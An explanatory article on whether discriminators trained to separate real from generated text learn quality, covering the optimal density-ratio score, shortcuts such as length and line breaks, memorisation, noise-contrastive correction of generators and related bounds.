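# Does a discriminator trained on real and generated text learn what good text is?

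## Judging text with a classifier trained on real and generated examples

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell real text from generated text. Its makers label examples of both kinds by source and train the classifier to estimate the probability that a new text is real. Real text usually comes from people and usually hasn't been selected for quality. Generated text comes from a language model. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used discriminators to evaluate text-generating systems and to train better ones, on the assumption that text that looks real is good. Quality here means how good informed readers judge a text to be for its purpose, whoever or whatever wrote it. The training labels contain no such judgments, only the source of each text.

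A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Decoding is the process of picking words from those probabilities to produce a whole text. Beam search keeps a handful of likely continuations at each step and returns the most probable one it finds. Sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable words. A high temperature gives varied text with some mistakes, while a low one gives safe, repetitive text. In *Judge the Judges*, a study of machine-written product reviews, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) ran one model at three temperatures and evaluated the results as three separate generators. Because decoding affects the text this much, "generator" here means a language model together with its decoding settings.

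### How to build one

Suppose a customer posts this review of a paperback on Amazon: "Slow start, but the last hundred pages kept me up past two. Binding already cracked." This invented review will go through the same steps as in Gârbacea and colleagues' experiment.

They began with a public collection of Amazon reviews of books, electronics and movies, dropped rare products, inactive users and very long reviews, and split the rest at random into three parts. They used two parts to train and tune the generators. Suppose the paperback review fell into the third, which no generator had seen. Eleven generators then produced 32,500 reviews each. A twelfth, a ready-made Google model trained mainly on news, produced 6,680 and served as a sanity check, since a reliable judge should not rank it above models trained on reviews.

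The researchers mixed the generated reviews with the real ones from the third part. They labeled every text from Amazon "real" and every text from a generator "generated", so the paperback review was labeled "real" because of where it came from. They then made a second random split, using 22,750 of each generator's 32,500 reviews to train the discriminators, 3,250 for validation and 6,500 for testing.

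The discriminator takes a review as input and outputs a probability that the review is real. Training adjusts the discriminator's internal numbers to raise that probability for real reviews and lower it for generated ones. Results on the validation set are used to decide when to stop. The test set is held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. If the paperback review is in the training set, the discriminator receives it with the answer, perhaps many times, whereas in the test set it has to score the review without the answer. A score of 0.8 counts as a verdict of "real", which is correct. Detection accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, and random guessing would get 50% on equal numbers of real and generated texts.

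According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks, the discriminator's goal is to output the probability that its input is real, assuming that half of all its inputs are. A score of 0.8 therefore means an estimated 80% chance that the text is real, given an equal mix of real text and text from a particular generator. For an ideal discriminator, the score depends only on the density ratio, which is the text's probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the generator. The same book review can therefore deserve a different score if the generator changes.

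The method has variants. Gârbacea and colleagues pooled the output of all their generators and trained seven discriminators on it: three neural networks and four simpler classifiers that use single words, word pairs and word triples. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) took pairs of emails and replies and replaced the reply in half of them with a generated one. Their discriminator classified each reply as real or generated, given the message it answered, and was right 62.5% of the time. The generators in these experiments were recurrent neural networks, far weaker than current language models, but the same method can be applied to text from other generators.

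The classifier's judgment depends on its labels, which are crude because they record only whether a review is real or generated. A careless one-line review from Amazon is therefore a positive example, and a clear, useful generated review is a negative one. Gârbacea and colleagues point out that some Amazon reviews may have been written by bots, in which case even the source label is wrong.

### Three uses, and what each assumes

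The most common use is to score a generator by the discriminator's error rate. The more often generated text passes as real, the better the generator is assumed to be. This requires a competent discriminator, because one that guesses at random is wrong half the time regardless of how good the text is. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, state that the method treats the evaluator as perfect. The method also assumes that any detectable difference from real text is a defect. A generator that wrote better reviews than Amazon's customers do would score badly because its reviews would be easy to distinguish from theirs.

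A second use of the discriminator is to score individual texts. Kannan and Vinyals sampled 100 replies to each of 100 emails and ranked them by the discriminator's score. Treating this as a ranking by quality requires much stronger assumptions than using the error rate does. The paperback review scores 0.8, and another customer's longer, more careful review might score 0.6. Both reviews are real and would have the same label if used in training, so the discriminator isn't trained to score one above the other. If the better review does score higher, that is a by-product of learning to distinguish real text from generated text.

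The score can also serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output is given a reward, and training shifts the model towards outputs with higher rewards. Li and colleagues trained a dialogue system this way, using the discriminator's probability of "human" as the reward. This use requires the score to keep measuring the same thing as the generator changes to raise it. If the score depends on a feature that merely accompanies good text in the original data, the generator can learn to produce that feature without producing good text.

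The method is attractive in all three cases because nobody has to label text for quality. Human judgement is expensive. Gârbacea and colleagues hired 900 people and collected 18,000 judgements to cover 3,600 reviews, and these only recorded whether a review seemed real or fake. Sometimes human judgement is impossible to get. Kannan and Vinyals studied Smart Reply, Google's feature for suggesting email replies, whose engineers could not read the private messages it handled. Training a classifier to predict human ratings would mean paying for the ratings only once, but Kannan and Vinyals expected such a classifier to do badly on systems unlike the ones it had learned from, and expected researchers to find its weak spots. A discriminator needs only real text and a generator, so anyone with a new system can train a new discriminator.

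Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, write that an evaluation method should run automatically, give the same result when repeated, agree with human judgements, tell different systems apart and explain which features matter. A discriminator with fixed settings meets the first two requirements almost by construction, but its agreement with human judgements is not guaranteed.

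### From the imitation game to adversarial evaluation

The idea of judging a machine by people's failure to recognise it goes back to Alan Turing. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator questions two hidden players, a man and a woman, and has to say which is which. A machine then takes one player's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. The interrogator's error rate thus serves as a grade, though for thinking rather than prose. In a passage reproduced in MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Turing also wanted the answers typewritten, because he saw that a judge can get the right answer from a cue, such as tone of voice, that has nothing to do with what is being tested.

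In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) train two neural networks in alternation. The generator turns random noise into imitations of the training data, in their case handwritten digits, faces and small photographs. The discriminator estimates the probability that a picture came from the data rather than the generator, and the generator learns to fool it. In theory, training ends when the imitations match the data's distribution exactly and the discriminator gives every picture a probability of one half.

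The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls a generator good if we cannot tell its data from real data. It connects this idea with the two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. "Good" here means faithful to the real data, so a generator trained on dull reviews passes the test by producing equally dull ones.

A discriminator's feedback can improve an image generator through small corrections, because the colors in an image can change slightly. This is harder with text, because a word can only stay the same or be replaced by another word. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) therefore used a discriminator only to evaluate the generator after training. Li and colleagues credit that paper with the first use of what is now called adversarial evaluation.

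Bowman and colleagues removed the last fifth of sentences from e-books, mostly fiction, and used two language models to complete them. One was a standard recurrent model, and the other was a new model of their own that keeps a summary of the whole sentence. To test how well classifiers could detect the generated endings, they assembled 320,000 sentences, half intact and half with machine-written endings, and used 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. They measured adversarial error, the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50%, so a lower figure is better for the generator. A classifier that used only which words occurred scored 28.3 points above chance against the standard model and 22.4 against the new one. A neural classifier that took word order into account scored 38.9 and 35.6. The new model had a lower adversarial error with both classifiers, but the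 neural classifier still distinguished its sentences from intact ones with about 86% accuracy.

### Four things a discriminator could have learned

A discriminator's high accuracy on its training data has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once.

The discriminator may have memorised its examples. In that case, the phrase about the cracked binding occurs in one training review labelled "real", and the discriminator has stored the connection. Its success on the training examples would not carry over to new ones from the same sources. The resulting gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy is a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that optimising a discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would result in overfitting. The usual test, and also the usual remedy, is to score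 reviews that were not in the training set.

A shortcut is a feature that separates the two classes in a dataset but has no bearing on quality, and a held-out set from the same sources won't reveal it. Suppose four in five real reviews run to more than fifty words and four in five generated ones do not. A discriminator that only counts words will be right 80% of the time on the training set and about 80% of the time on the held-out set, because the same customers and generators supplied both. It would also classify sixty words of gibberish as real. Kannan and Vinyals found something similar. Their discriminator's scores correlated strongly with length, and it favoured longer replies even when they were incoherent.

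Preparing the data can also introduce shortcuts. Before showing reviews to human judges, Gârbacea and colleagues replaced words outside the vocabulary with a marker. They took care to do this in both classes, and the marker made up 2.5% of the real text and 2.2% of the generated text. If they had marked only one class, the marker alone would have revealed the source.

The discriminator may instead have learned patterns specific to one generator. The standard model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment wrote its sentences from right to left, so it chose the final word first, and its beam search limited that choice to the same fifteen candidates every time. This made the endings repetitive, which is why a classifier with no information about word order could do so well. A different decoding method might have removed this pattern and much of the classifier's advantage. The held-out sentences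 did not reveal this dependence on one generator, because their endings came from the same model with the same settings.

Habits and shortcuts overlap. Short replies, for example, are a habit of some generators and a shortcut in any dataset that contains them. Some habits can also be relevant to quality. Kannan and Vinyals' discriminator also gave lower scores to stock replies such as "Thank you!", which people had already noticed as a weakness of the system. But Kannan and Vinyals cautioned that favoring rarer language doesn't prove that a discriminator favors better replies.

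The remaining possibility is that the discriminator has learned quality, even though its labels only mark text as real or generated. If generated reviews contradict themselves and real ones mostly don't, then recognising contradictions is a good way to recognise generated reviews. The people who judged reviews in Gârbacea and colleagues' study gave bad grammar, wrong words and contradictory arguments as reasons for calling a review fake. But they also called reviews fake for being too formal or lacking emotion, which can be true of a good review. The argument also weakens as generators improve, because once generated reviews are as sound as real ones, the remaining differences have little to do with soundness.

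Discussions of discriminators tend to name overfitting as the danger. *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue* (2021), for example, notes that adversarial evaluation needs no human quality ratings but lists potential overfitting as its problem. A good result on held-out data is evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't show that the discriminator has learned quality. The discriminator may be counting words, if the two classes differ in length, or recognising endings that the generator uses often. These are real differences between the sources, so they also appear in held-out data, and training on more data from the same sources only makes them easier to learn.

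To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the sources or hold them constant. One way is to test the discriminator on text from a held-out generator, whose output was not used in training. Another is within-source ranking, in which the discriminator ranks texts by quality when all of them are real or all come from one generator, so knowing the source doesn't help. Li and colleagues added control tasks with a known right answer, such as using the classifier to separate one set of human dialogue from another, where any accuracy other than 50% indicates a fault.

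## What a perfect discriminator would score

A discriminator with unlimited examples and capacity would find every real difference between the two sources and could not overfit to accidental ones. A short calculation gives the score it would assign to any text. More data and a bigger network can only bring a practical discriminator's scores closer to these ideal scores, so they can't add anything the ideal scores lack.

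Let p(x) be the probability of a text x under the real distribution and q(x) its probability under the generator. Suppose that all text falls into four kinds, in the invented proportions below, and treat each kind as a single text. The people in this example often ramble. The generator rarely rambles or writes anything vivid, but one in five of its texts repeats itself in a loop.

| Kind of text | Real, p | Generator, q | Ratio p/q | Perfect score |
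|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and competent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.417 |
| Vivid | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.750 |
| Error-filled rambling | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.857 |
| Repetitive loops | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.200 |

A mix of 1,000 real texts and 1,000 generated ones contains, on average, 500 real plain texts and 700 generated plain texts, so a plain text from the mix has a 500 in 1,200 chance of being real. This is the 0.417 in the last column, and the other scores are calculated the same way.

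### Deriving the score

The general formula is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which Goodfellow and colleagues proved is the best response to any fixed generator under the usual training objective. That objective gives the discriminator log D(x) points for each real text and log(1 − D(x)) points for each generated one. Both are at most zero and fall without limit as the discriminator becomes more confident of the wrong answer. A discriminator that gave vivid text a score of 1 would get zero points, the maximum, for each real vivid text, but an infinite penalty for any generated one.

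In an equal mix, the text x contributes ½ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))] to the average. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) finds the best value of D(x) by setting the slope of this expression to zero, which gives p/D = q/(1 − D). Multiplying out gives p(1 − D) = qD, so D = p/(p + q). The derivation treats each text separately. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, which sets it as an exercise, assumes that the discriminator's value at each point is independent of its value everywhere else. A neural network's values aren't independent, because changing its weights to raise the score of one review also changes the scores of others.

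Dividing D by 1 − D gives the odds that the text is real, and these odds equal p/q. Taking logarithms,

log [D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log p(x) − log q(x).

The left side is the logit, which a neural classifier computes before converting it into a probability. For a perfect discriminator, the logit is the logarithm of the density ratio. If the paperback review's score of 0.8 came from such a discriminator, people would be four times as likely as the generator to write that review. For the longer, more careful review, which scored 0.6, the ratio would be 1.5. A text's rarity alone doesn't affect its score. A review with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ among real reviews and 10⁻⁶¹ under the generator scores 10/11, or 0.91.

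Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that the best discriminator needs only a text's probability under the reference distribution and its probability under the model. Two texts with the same ratio of these probabilities receive the same score, even if one is much better than the other.

The formula changes when the classes are unequal in size. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, include the number of artificial examples per real one, ν, and the best score becomes p/(p + νq). With three generated texts for every real one, the vivid text's score drops from 0.75 to 0.50. Every logit falls by log ν, so the order of the texts stays the same, but interpreting a score of 0.75 requires knowing the ratio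 of generated to real texts.

### The best possible accuracy

To turn its scores into labels, the perfect discriminator picks the source more likely to have produced each text. In the example, it labels vivid and rambling texts as real, and plain and repetitive ones as generated. It correctly labels 45% of the real texts and 90% of the generated ones, for an average accuracy of 67.5%.

The general result uses the total variation distance, or TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q:

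TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

Here it is half of 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.15, or 0.35. A TV of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means that no text could have come from both. The appendix of *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) derives the link with accuracy. On each text, the best classifier is right as often as the likelier source produces it, so its accuracy is half the sum of the larger of p and q. The larger of two numbers is half of their sum plus half of their difference. Since p and q each sum to 1, the best balanced accuracy is

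½ + TV/2.

With a TV of 0.35, this again gives 67.5%. The remaining 32.5% is error that no discriminator can remove. Schnell (2026) presents the same identity in *Who Wrote This?* as a limit on detectors of AI-written essays, and stresses that the overlap is a property of the statistical experiment and not of the classifier. Changing the experiment can help. A longer excerpt that includes the shorter one can't lower the best possible accuracy, since a discriminator could ignore the extra words, but it may not raise it either.

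A practical discriminator can't beat the best one, so by the same identity, twice its accuracy minus one is a lower bound on TV, apart from sampling error. Kannan and Vinyals' discriminator was 62.5% accurate, so the real and generated email replies were at least 0.25 apart. Bowman and colleagues' neural classifier scored 35.6 points above chance, so their new model's sentences were at least 0.71 from the intact ones. These figures measure how far apart the sources are but don't show which is better, because swapping p and q leaves TV unchanged. Swapping the labels only turns every score D into 1 − D.

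### A high score for bad text

In the example, the perfect discriminator scores the loops lowest, as a good critic would. But it scores the error-filled rambling highest, at 0.857, above the vivid text at 0.75 and the plain, competent text at 0.417. This is because people in the example ramble six times as often as the generator does. Errors are therefore good evidence that a person wrote the text, and a discriminator that ignored them would be less accurate.

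An excellent sentence can also score close to zero. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a reference source that picks evenly from a set of sentences and a generator that always returns the same sentence from that set. If the set contains 1,000 sentences, the repeated one has a probability of 0.001 under the reference and 1 under the generator, so it scores about 0.001. The other 999 score 1. The repeated sentence would get the same score even if it were the best in the set. A human judge who saw it once and didn't know that the generator always returns it would have no reason to object.

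Hashimoto and colleagues found a similar split in real systems. They estimated the best discriminator's error from two features of each sentence. One was its log-probability under the generator, divided by its length. The other was the average rating from 20 crowdworkers, who judged from 1 to 5 how typical the sentence was. The ratings stood in for the unknown p, and on a set of Reddit comments they had a correlation of 0.92 with how often a sentence occurred. A classifier then labeled each sentence as real or generated according to the 16 sentences closest to it on these two features.

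One of their tests used a model that writes headlines for news stories, with 100 real and 100 generated headlines. At a temperature of 1.0, the classifier was right 71% of the time from the ratings alone and 73.5% with both features. At a temperature of 0.7, its accuracy from the ratings fell to 54%, close to guessing, while its accuracy with both features rose to 87%. Lowering the temperature made the headlines look much more normal to readers but much easier to detect with both features, because the generator now kept to its most probable wordings. The sample is small, and a rating of typicality is only a rough measure of quality, but the result matches what the formula predicts when a generator's output becomes more conservative and less varied.

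### The same text with a different generator

If the people stay the same but a new generator writes 50% plain text, 10% vivid text, 30% rambling and 10% loops, the perfect scores become 0.50, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.33, in that order. TV falls to 0.05 and the best accuracy to 52.5%. Rambling drops from first place to a tie with plain text, although the text itself hasn't changed. This generator rambles exactly as often as people do, so rambling no longer helps the discriminator tell them apart.

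If a generator produced only vivid text, the best accuracy would rise to 92.5%. Vivid text would score 0.13, because the generator would write it far more often than people do, while plain text, rambling and loops would all score 1.

When a discriminator is trained on several generators, as in Gârbacea and colleagues' study, q is the average of their distributions, weighted by how much text each contributed. A phrase that one generator overuses can then lower the score of any text that contains it, including text from generators that don't overuse it. Adding or removing a generator therefore changes how text from all of them is scored.

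The other half of the ratio, p, also depends on whose writing is chosen as the real text. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since genre, age, education and native language all affect it. A discriminator trained on Amazon reviews estimates how much more often Amazon's reviewers write a given text than the generator does. If newspaper critics supplied the real examples instead, p would change, and so would the scores.

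The formula also applies when the discriminator receives something other than the whole text. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator to train current language models, and warns that one working on raw text can fix on any statistical difference, such as verbosity, word choice or formatting. The paper therefore extracts selected features first, such as a summary of a story's narrative arc, which prevents the discriminator from using the formatting. A perfect discriminator's score for a story is then how often people's stories have that arc, divided by the sum of that frequency and the generator's. The discriminator can still favor good arcs over bad ones only where people and the generator differ in how often they write them.

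### Text that neither source would produce

The formula fails when p and q are both zero, because it then divides zero by zero. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof leaves the discriminator undefined on such inputs. Schnell treats the same case as a failure of the model, which has assigned zero probability to something that has just happened. A trained network still produces a number, but neither the real nor the generated text supplied examples that could have corrected it. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020), for instance, the discriminators rated blocks of random text as more real than real text.

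A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives even gibberish a tiny positive probability, so the ratio may exist in theory. But learning the ratio for gibberish would take more examples than anyone could generate.

Some decoding methods give some texts a probability of exactly zero. In top-k sampling, the generator picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from only the k most probable. Bakhtin and colleagues used k = 10 in some experiments. That generator can't produce a text with any token outside the top ten at its position. If a real text contains one, q = 0 and a perfect discriminator gives the text a score of exactly 1, whether the token is an inspired word choice or a typo.

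The formula defines a perfect discriminator's score only for text that at least one of its two original sources produces. This leaves gaps that matter whenever the discriminator scores text from a third source, or from a generator that has changed during training.

### When the ratio follows quality

The perfect score would rank text by quality if and only if better text always had a higher ratio p/q, meaning it was more over-represented among the real examples. It isn't enough for people to write better than the generator on average.

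A generator can meet this condition. Suppose it writes 40% plain text, 5% vivid text, 35% rambling and 20% loops, while the mix of human text stays the same. Vivid text now scores 0.75, plain text 0.56, rambling 0.46 and loops 0.20, which is the right order. But the best possible accuracy is only 60%, compared with 67.5% against the original generator, where the order was wrong. Higher detection accuracy therefore doesn't show that the ranking follows quality.

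A partial test could also be misleading. The original scores put four of the six pairs in the right order but get both comparisons of rambling with better text wrong. A researcher who checked pairs at random would find 67% agreement with good judges, well above chance, and might think the discriminator had roughly learned quality, despite its consistent error on rambling.

Contradictions in generated text help meet the condition if people mostly avoid them, but misspellings work against it if people make them and the generator doesn't. A generator that is better than people in one respect and worse in another will usually break the condition, because the two differences move the ratio in opposite directions.

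Another way to meet the condition is to choose the real examples for quality. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the reference distribution could be expert writing rather than ordinary human writing. Suppose an editor keeps only good examples, so that 75% of the real texts are plain and competent and 25% are vivid. Against the original generator, vivid text would score 0.83, plain text 0.52, and rambling and loops 0. This order is right, except that rambling and loops tie. But the improvement comes from the editor's judgement, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Even then, the discriminator would penalise a good kind of text if the generator wrote it much more often than the experts did.

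### Using the score to correct a generator

The same ratio that makes a poor measure of quality is exactly what is needed to correct an imitation. If the logit equals log p(x) − log q(x), then

p(x) = q(x) × exp(logit(x)).

Multiplying the generator's probability for a text by the exponential of the discriminator's logit gives that text's probability under the real distribution. In the original example, the multipliers are the ratios in the table. The corrected probabilities are 0.70 × 0.714 = 0.50 for plain text, 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 for vivid text, 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 for rambling text, and 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 for loops. The corrected generator produces each kind of text exactly as often as the people do.

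The idea comes from noise-contrastive estimation, a way of learning an unknown distribution by comparing it with a known one. Gutmann and Hyvärinen train a classifier to separate real data from artificial noise whose probabilities they can calculate. The classifier supplies the ratio of the two distributions, and multiplying that ratio by the noise distribution gives the data distribution. They recommend noise that resembles the data in some respect, because if the noise is too different, the classifier can separate the two without learning much about the data's structure.

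*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed language model as the noise and trains a discriminator, with the ordinary discriminator loss, to tell real text from the model's output. The energy is the negative of the discriminator's logit, so real-looking text has low energy. The combined model multiplies the language model's probability by exp(−energy). It is called "residual" because the energy corrects what the language model got wrong.

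In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the model received 120 tokens of a text and generated the next 40, each from a vocabulary of 50,096. For a perfect discriminator, the corrected probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. For an imperfect one they may not, and checking directly would require adding about 10¹⁸⁸ terms, so they estimated the sum from samples. To generate text, they drew many continuations from the language model, scored each one and picked one at random with a probability proportional to exp(logit). In the four-kind example, 1,000 draws contain about 700 plain texts, 50 vivid ones, 50 rambling ones and 200 loops. After weighting, the final choice has a 30% chance of being one of the 50 rambling texts.

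The exact result assumes, among other things, that the generator gives some probability to every text people might write. If it never produced vivid text, q would be zero and no multiplier could raise it to 0.15. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the example of data that are always positive and noise that is always negative, where the comparison reveals nothing about the shape of the data. Top-k sampling violates this assumption, though it often makes individual samples better.

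The discriminator must also be flexible enough to represent the log ratio everywhere and have unlimited data from both sources. The requirement is stricter when the task is to continue a given text, because the corrected probabilities must add up to 1 for every possible opening. Ma and Collins (2018) proved in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that a ranking version of the method needs weaker assumptions than the classification version. In the ranking version, the model picks the real continuation from a group with the same opening, so any constant shared by the whole group cancels out.

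Resampling is also limited in practice because it can only choose among texts that the generator has already produced. Bakhtin and colleagues consider a generator that picks every word uniformly at random. A discriminator could easily tell its output from real text, but finding one good sentence in that output could take an exponential number of draws.

The correction works with a reasonably strong generator. Bakhtin and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts real text, so lower is better. On news articles, their base language model had a perplexity of 17.57, and adding a discriminator reduced it to about 14.6. An ordinary language model with more parameters than the combined system reached only 15.74. The corrected model also repeated itself slightly less, although still more than people do, and human judges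 preferred its continuations by a modest margin. The texts the discriminator scored lowest mostly contained repetitions. As with the loops in the example, making the generator more like people here also makes it better.

The method can also be used with models that don't write from left to right. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) applies noise-contrastive training to a diffusion model, which produces text by restoring a corrupted passage in steps. Generative adversarial networks have the same target, although the generator itself changes during training. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that with a perfect discriminator, training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between p and q.

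Matching the real distribution includes matching its flaws. In the example, the correction reduces loops from 20% to 5% and triples the share of vivid text, but it also raises rambling from 5% to 30%. Whether readers would prefer the result depends on how much they dislike loops compared with rambling, which the discriminator has no information about.

Improving quality would require a different multiplier. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) describes a method with nearly the same mathematical form. It adjusts a language model's probabilities token by token, using a reward in place of the negative energy, and the reward reflects a chosen principle rather than the difference between two sources. Suppose a reward multiplied the probability of vivid text by 4, left plain text alone and multiplied rambling and loops by 0.1. After rescaling the probabilities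 to sum to 1, the original generator would write about 76% plain text, 22% vivid text, 2% loops and less than 1% rambling. The TV between this output and the people's writing would be about 0.32, compared with zero for the exact imitation, but most readers would prefer this output. Somebody would still have to choose the multipliers, and source labels provide no basis for choosing them.

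## Memorising the training set

A practical discriminator has only a finite sample from each source, and nearly every review in that sample occurs once, under one label. Suppose we apply the formula D = p/(p + q) to the sample instead of the sources. If there are m real reviews, the paperback review makes up 1/m of them and none of the generated ones, so its best score is 1. By the same reasoning, the best score for every generated review in the sample is 0. A lookup table of the training reviews and their labels would therefore get the highest possible value of the training objective and 100% training accuracy, but it would not help with a new review.

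A neural network can imitate such a table if it has enough parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One of Bakhtin and colleagues' discriminators had 203 million parameters and trained on about 2.8 million real passages from Wikipedia, or roughly 70 parameters per passage. A network tends to learn widely shared features first, because each one reduces the error on many examples. Once it has learned those, it can raise its training score further only by using details of single examples, such as the cracked binding.

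### The gap between training and held-out accuracy

If a discriminator correctly classifies 99% of its training reviews and 76% of held-out ones, 23 points of its training accuracy don't carry over to new reviews. Its held-out accuracy is still 26 points above chance, so it has learned something that applies to new reviews as well as memorising some of the training set.

A more extreme case comes from *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which describes an image generator trained against a discriminator on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the researchers gave the discriminator only real photographs, it classified more than 98% of those in its training set as real, but only 50–55% of those in the validation set. They concluded that it was memorising the training set. This didn't bother them, because they needed it only to guide the generator,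 but it makes such a discriminator useless for scoring new material.

A small gap between training and held-out accuracy rules out memorisation as the explanation for high accuracy, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, on 27 superficial features of scientific texts. A model with so few adjustable numbers can't store thousands of documents. Yet on three of the datasets it reached a macro-F1 (an average over the two classes, with 1 as a perfect result) of 0.951 to 0.997, better than every detector they compared it with. The strongest cue was line breaks, because the human texts came from PDF files and kept their original breaks, while each generated text was a single block. When the researchers re-wrapped machine-written abstracts without changing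 a word, a public detector reversed 20–27% of its correct decisions. Held-out abstracts from the same files have the same line breaks, so a detector that relies on this cue can score well on them too.

### How many examples are enough

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) work out how much data prevents this kind of gap in adversarial training. They compare the distance between the real and generated distributions with the distance between finite samples from them. They define training as generalising if the two distances differ by at most a small error ε.

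An unlimited discriminator can memorise the training set instead of learning what good text is. Arora and colleagues compare a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions with a finite sample from it. An unlimited discriminator can separate the two completely by checking whether each point is in the sample, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2, its maximum, however large the sample.

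They therefore limit the discriminator to networks with N parameters and measure only the differences that such networks can detect. They call this the neural net distance. Their theorem guarantees an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − exp(−N), if the number of examples m from each source satisfies

m ≥ c N Δ² log(L L_φ N/ε) / ε².

The constant c is unspecified. The function φ converts scores into points during training, and in the usual objective it is the logarithm. Δ bounds the size of φ's values, L_φ bounds how steeply φ changes, and L bounds how fast the discriminator's output changes as its parameters change. Ignoring the formula's logarithmic factor, doubling the number of parameters doubles the required sample, and halving the error quadruples it.

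The required sample size depends on N because training chooses a discriminator after the sample is fixed. If a discriminator is chosen in advance, its average score on a large sample will be close to its true average. Among many candidates, however, some will do well on the sample by luck. Networks with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so a finite grid of networks can represent all of them. The grid grows exponentially with N, while the chance that the sample is misleading for a given network shrinks exponentially with mε². The sample must therefore grow in proportion to N/ε² to keep the chance of a misleading score anywhere in the grid small.

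If c, Δ and the logarithm all equal 1 and ε is 0.1, the guarantee requires about 20 billion examples from each source for a discriminator with 203 million parameters. Bakhtin and colleagues' largest corpus supplied about 136 million real passages, and their discriminator still got 88.4% of held-out cases right. A discriminator trained on fewer examples than the bound requires hasn't necessarily memorised them, because the theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, not a necessary one. Parameter count is also a crude measure of what a network can do. The bounds in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) depend on the sizes of the network's weights as well as the number of examples.

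The theorem is also limited to a softened version of the logarithm, because the ordinary logarithm has no lower limit and would make Δ infinite. The guarantee extends to a generator that changes during training, as long as the number of versions isn't extremely large. But it assumes that new examples come from the same distributions as the sample, and it doesn't determine which features the discriminator uses. A discriminator that only counts words, for example, would easily meet the condition because it has very few parameters.

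A discriminator too small to memorise its training set may also be too small to notice that the generator has memorised it. Arora and colleagues prove that a network with N parameters can't reliably distinguish a distribution from a sample of it containing roughly N/ε² examples. Such a discriminator couldn't reliably tell a generator that recited that many stored Amazon reviews from one that wrote new ones. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

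### Memorisation in image discriminators

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) observed discriminators memorising their training sets. They trained an image generator and its discriminator on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs. At first, the discriminator's scores for training photographs and generated images overlapped. As training went on, these scores drifted apart, and the scores for held-out photographs moved towards those for generated images. The generator's output then began to get worse, and did so sooner when there were fewer training photographs.

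They measured the drift with

r_v = (mean training score − mean validation score) / (mean training score − mean generated score),

where all scores are logits. Suppose the mean is 2 for training photographs, −1 for held-out ones and −2 for generated ones. Then r_v is 3/4, so held-out photographs have moved three quarters of the way to the generated ones. A value of 0 means no overfitting and 1 means complete overfitting.

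The drift probably goes in this direction because the generator supplies new images throughout training while the set of photographs stays the same. The discriminator can then do well by memorising the photographs and treating everything else as generated. The same could happen with a small collection of real reviews and an endless supply of generated ones. A careful customer's new review would then score low just because it was new.

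Karras and colleagues also used a measure that needs no validation set, r_t, which is the share of training photographs with positive logits minus the share with negative ones. It suits adversarial training, where the generator keeps improving and should prevent the discriminator from classifying nearly everything correctly. It would be misleading with a fixed generator, because a discriminator that correctly identified 92% of real passages in both the training and held-out data would have an r_t of 0.84 without having memorised anything.

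The discriminator's scores can reveal which images were in the training set. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) stud ​ies this as a privacy risk called membership inference. An attacker has a set of real images, knows that n of them were used in training, and has a copy of the discriminator. The attacker scores every image and guesses that the n highest-scoring ones are the training images.

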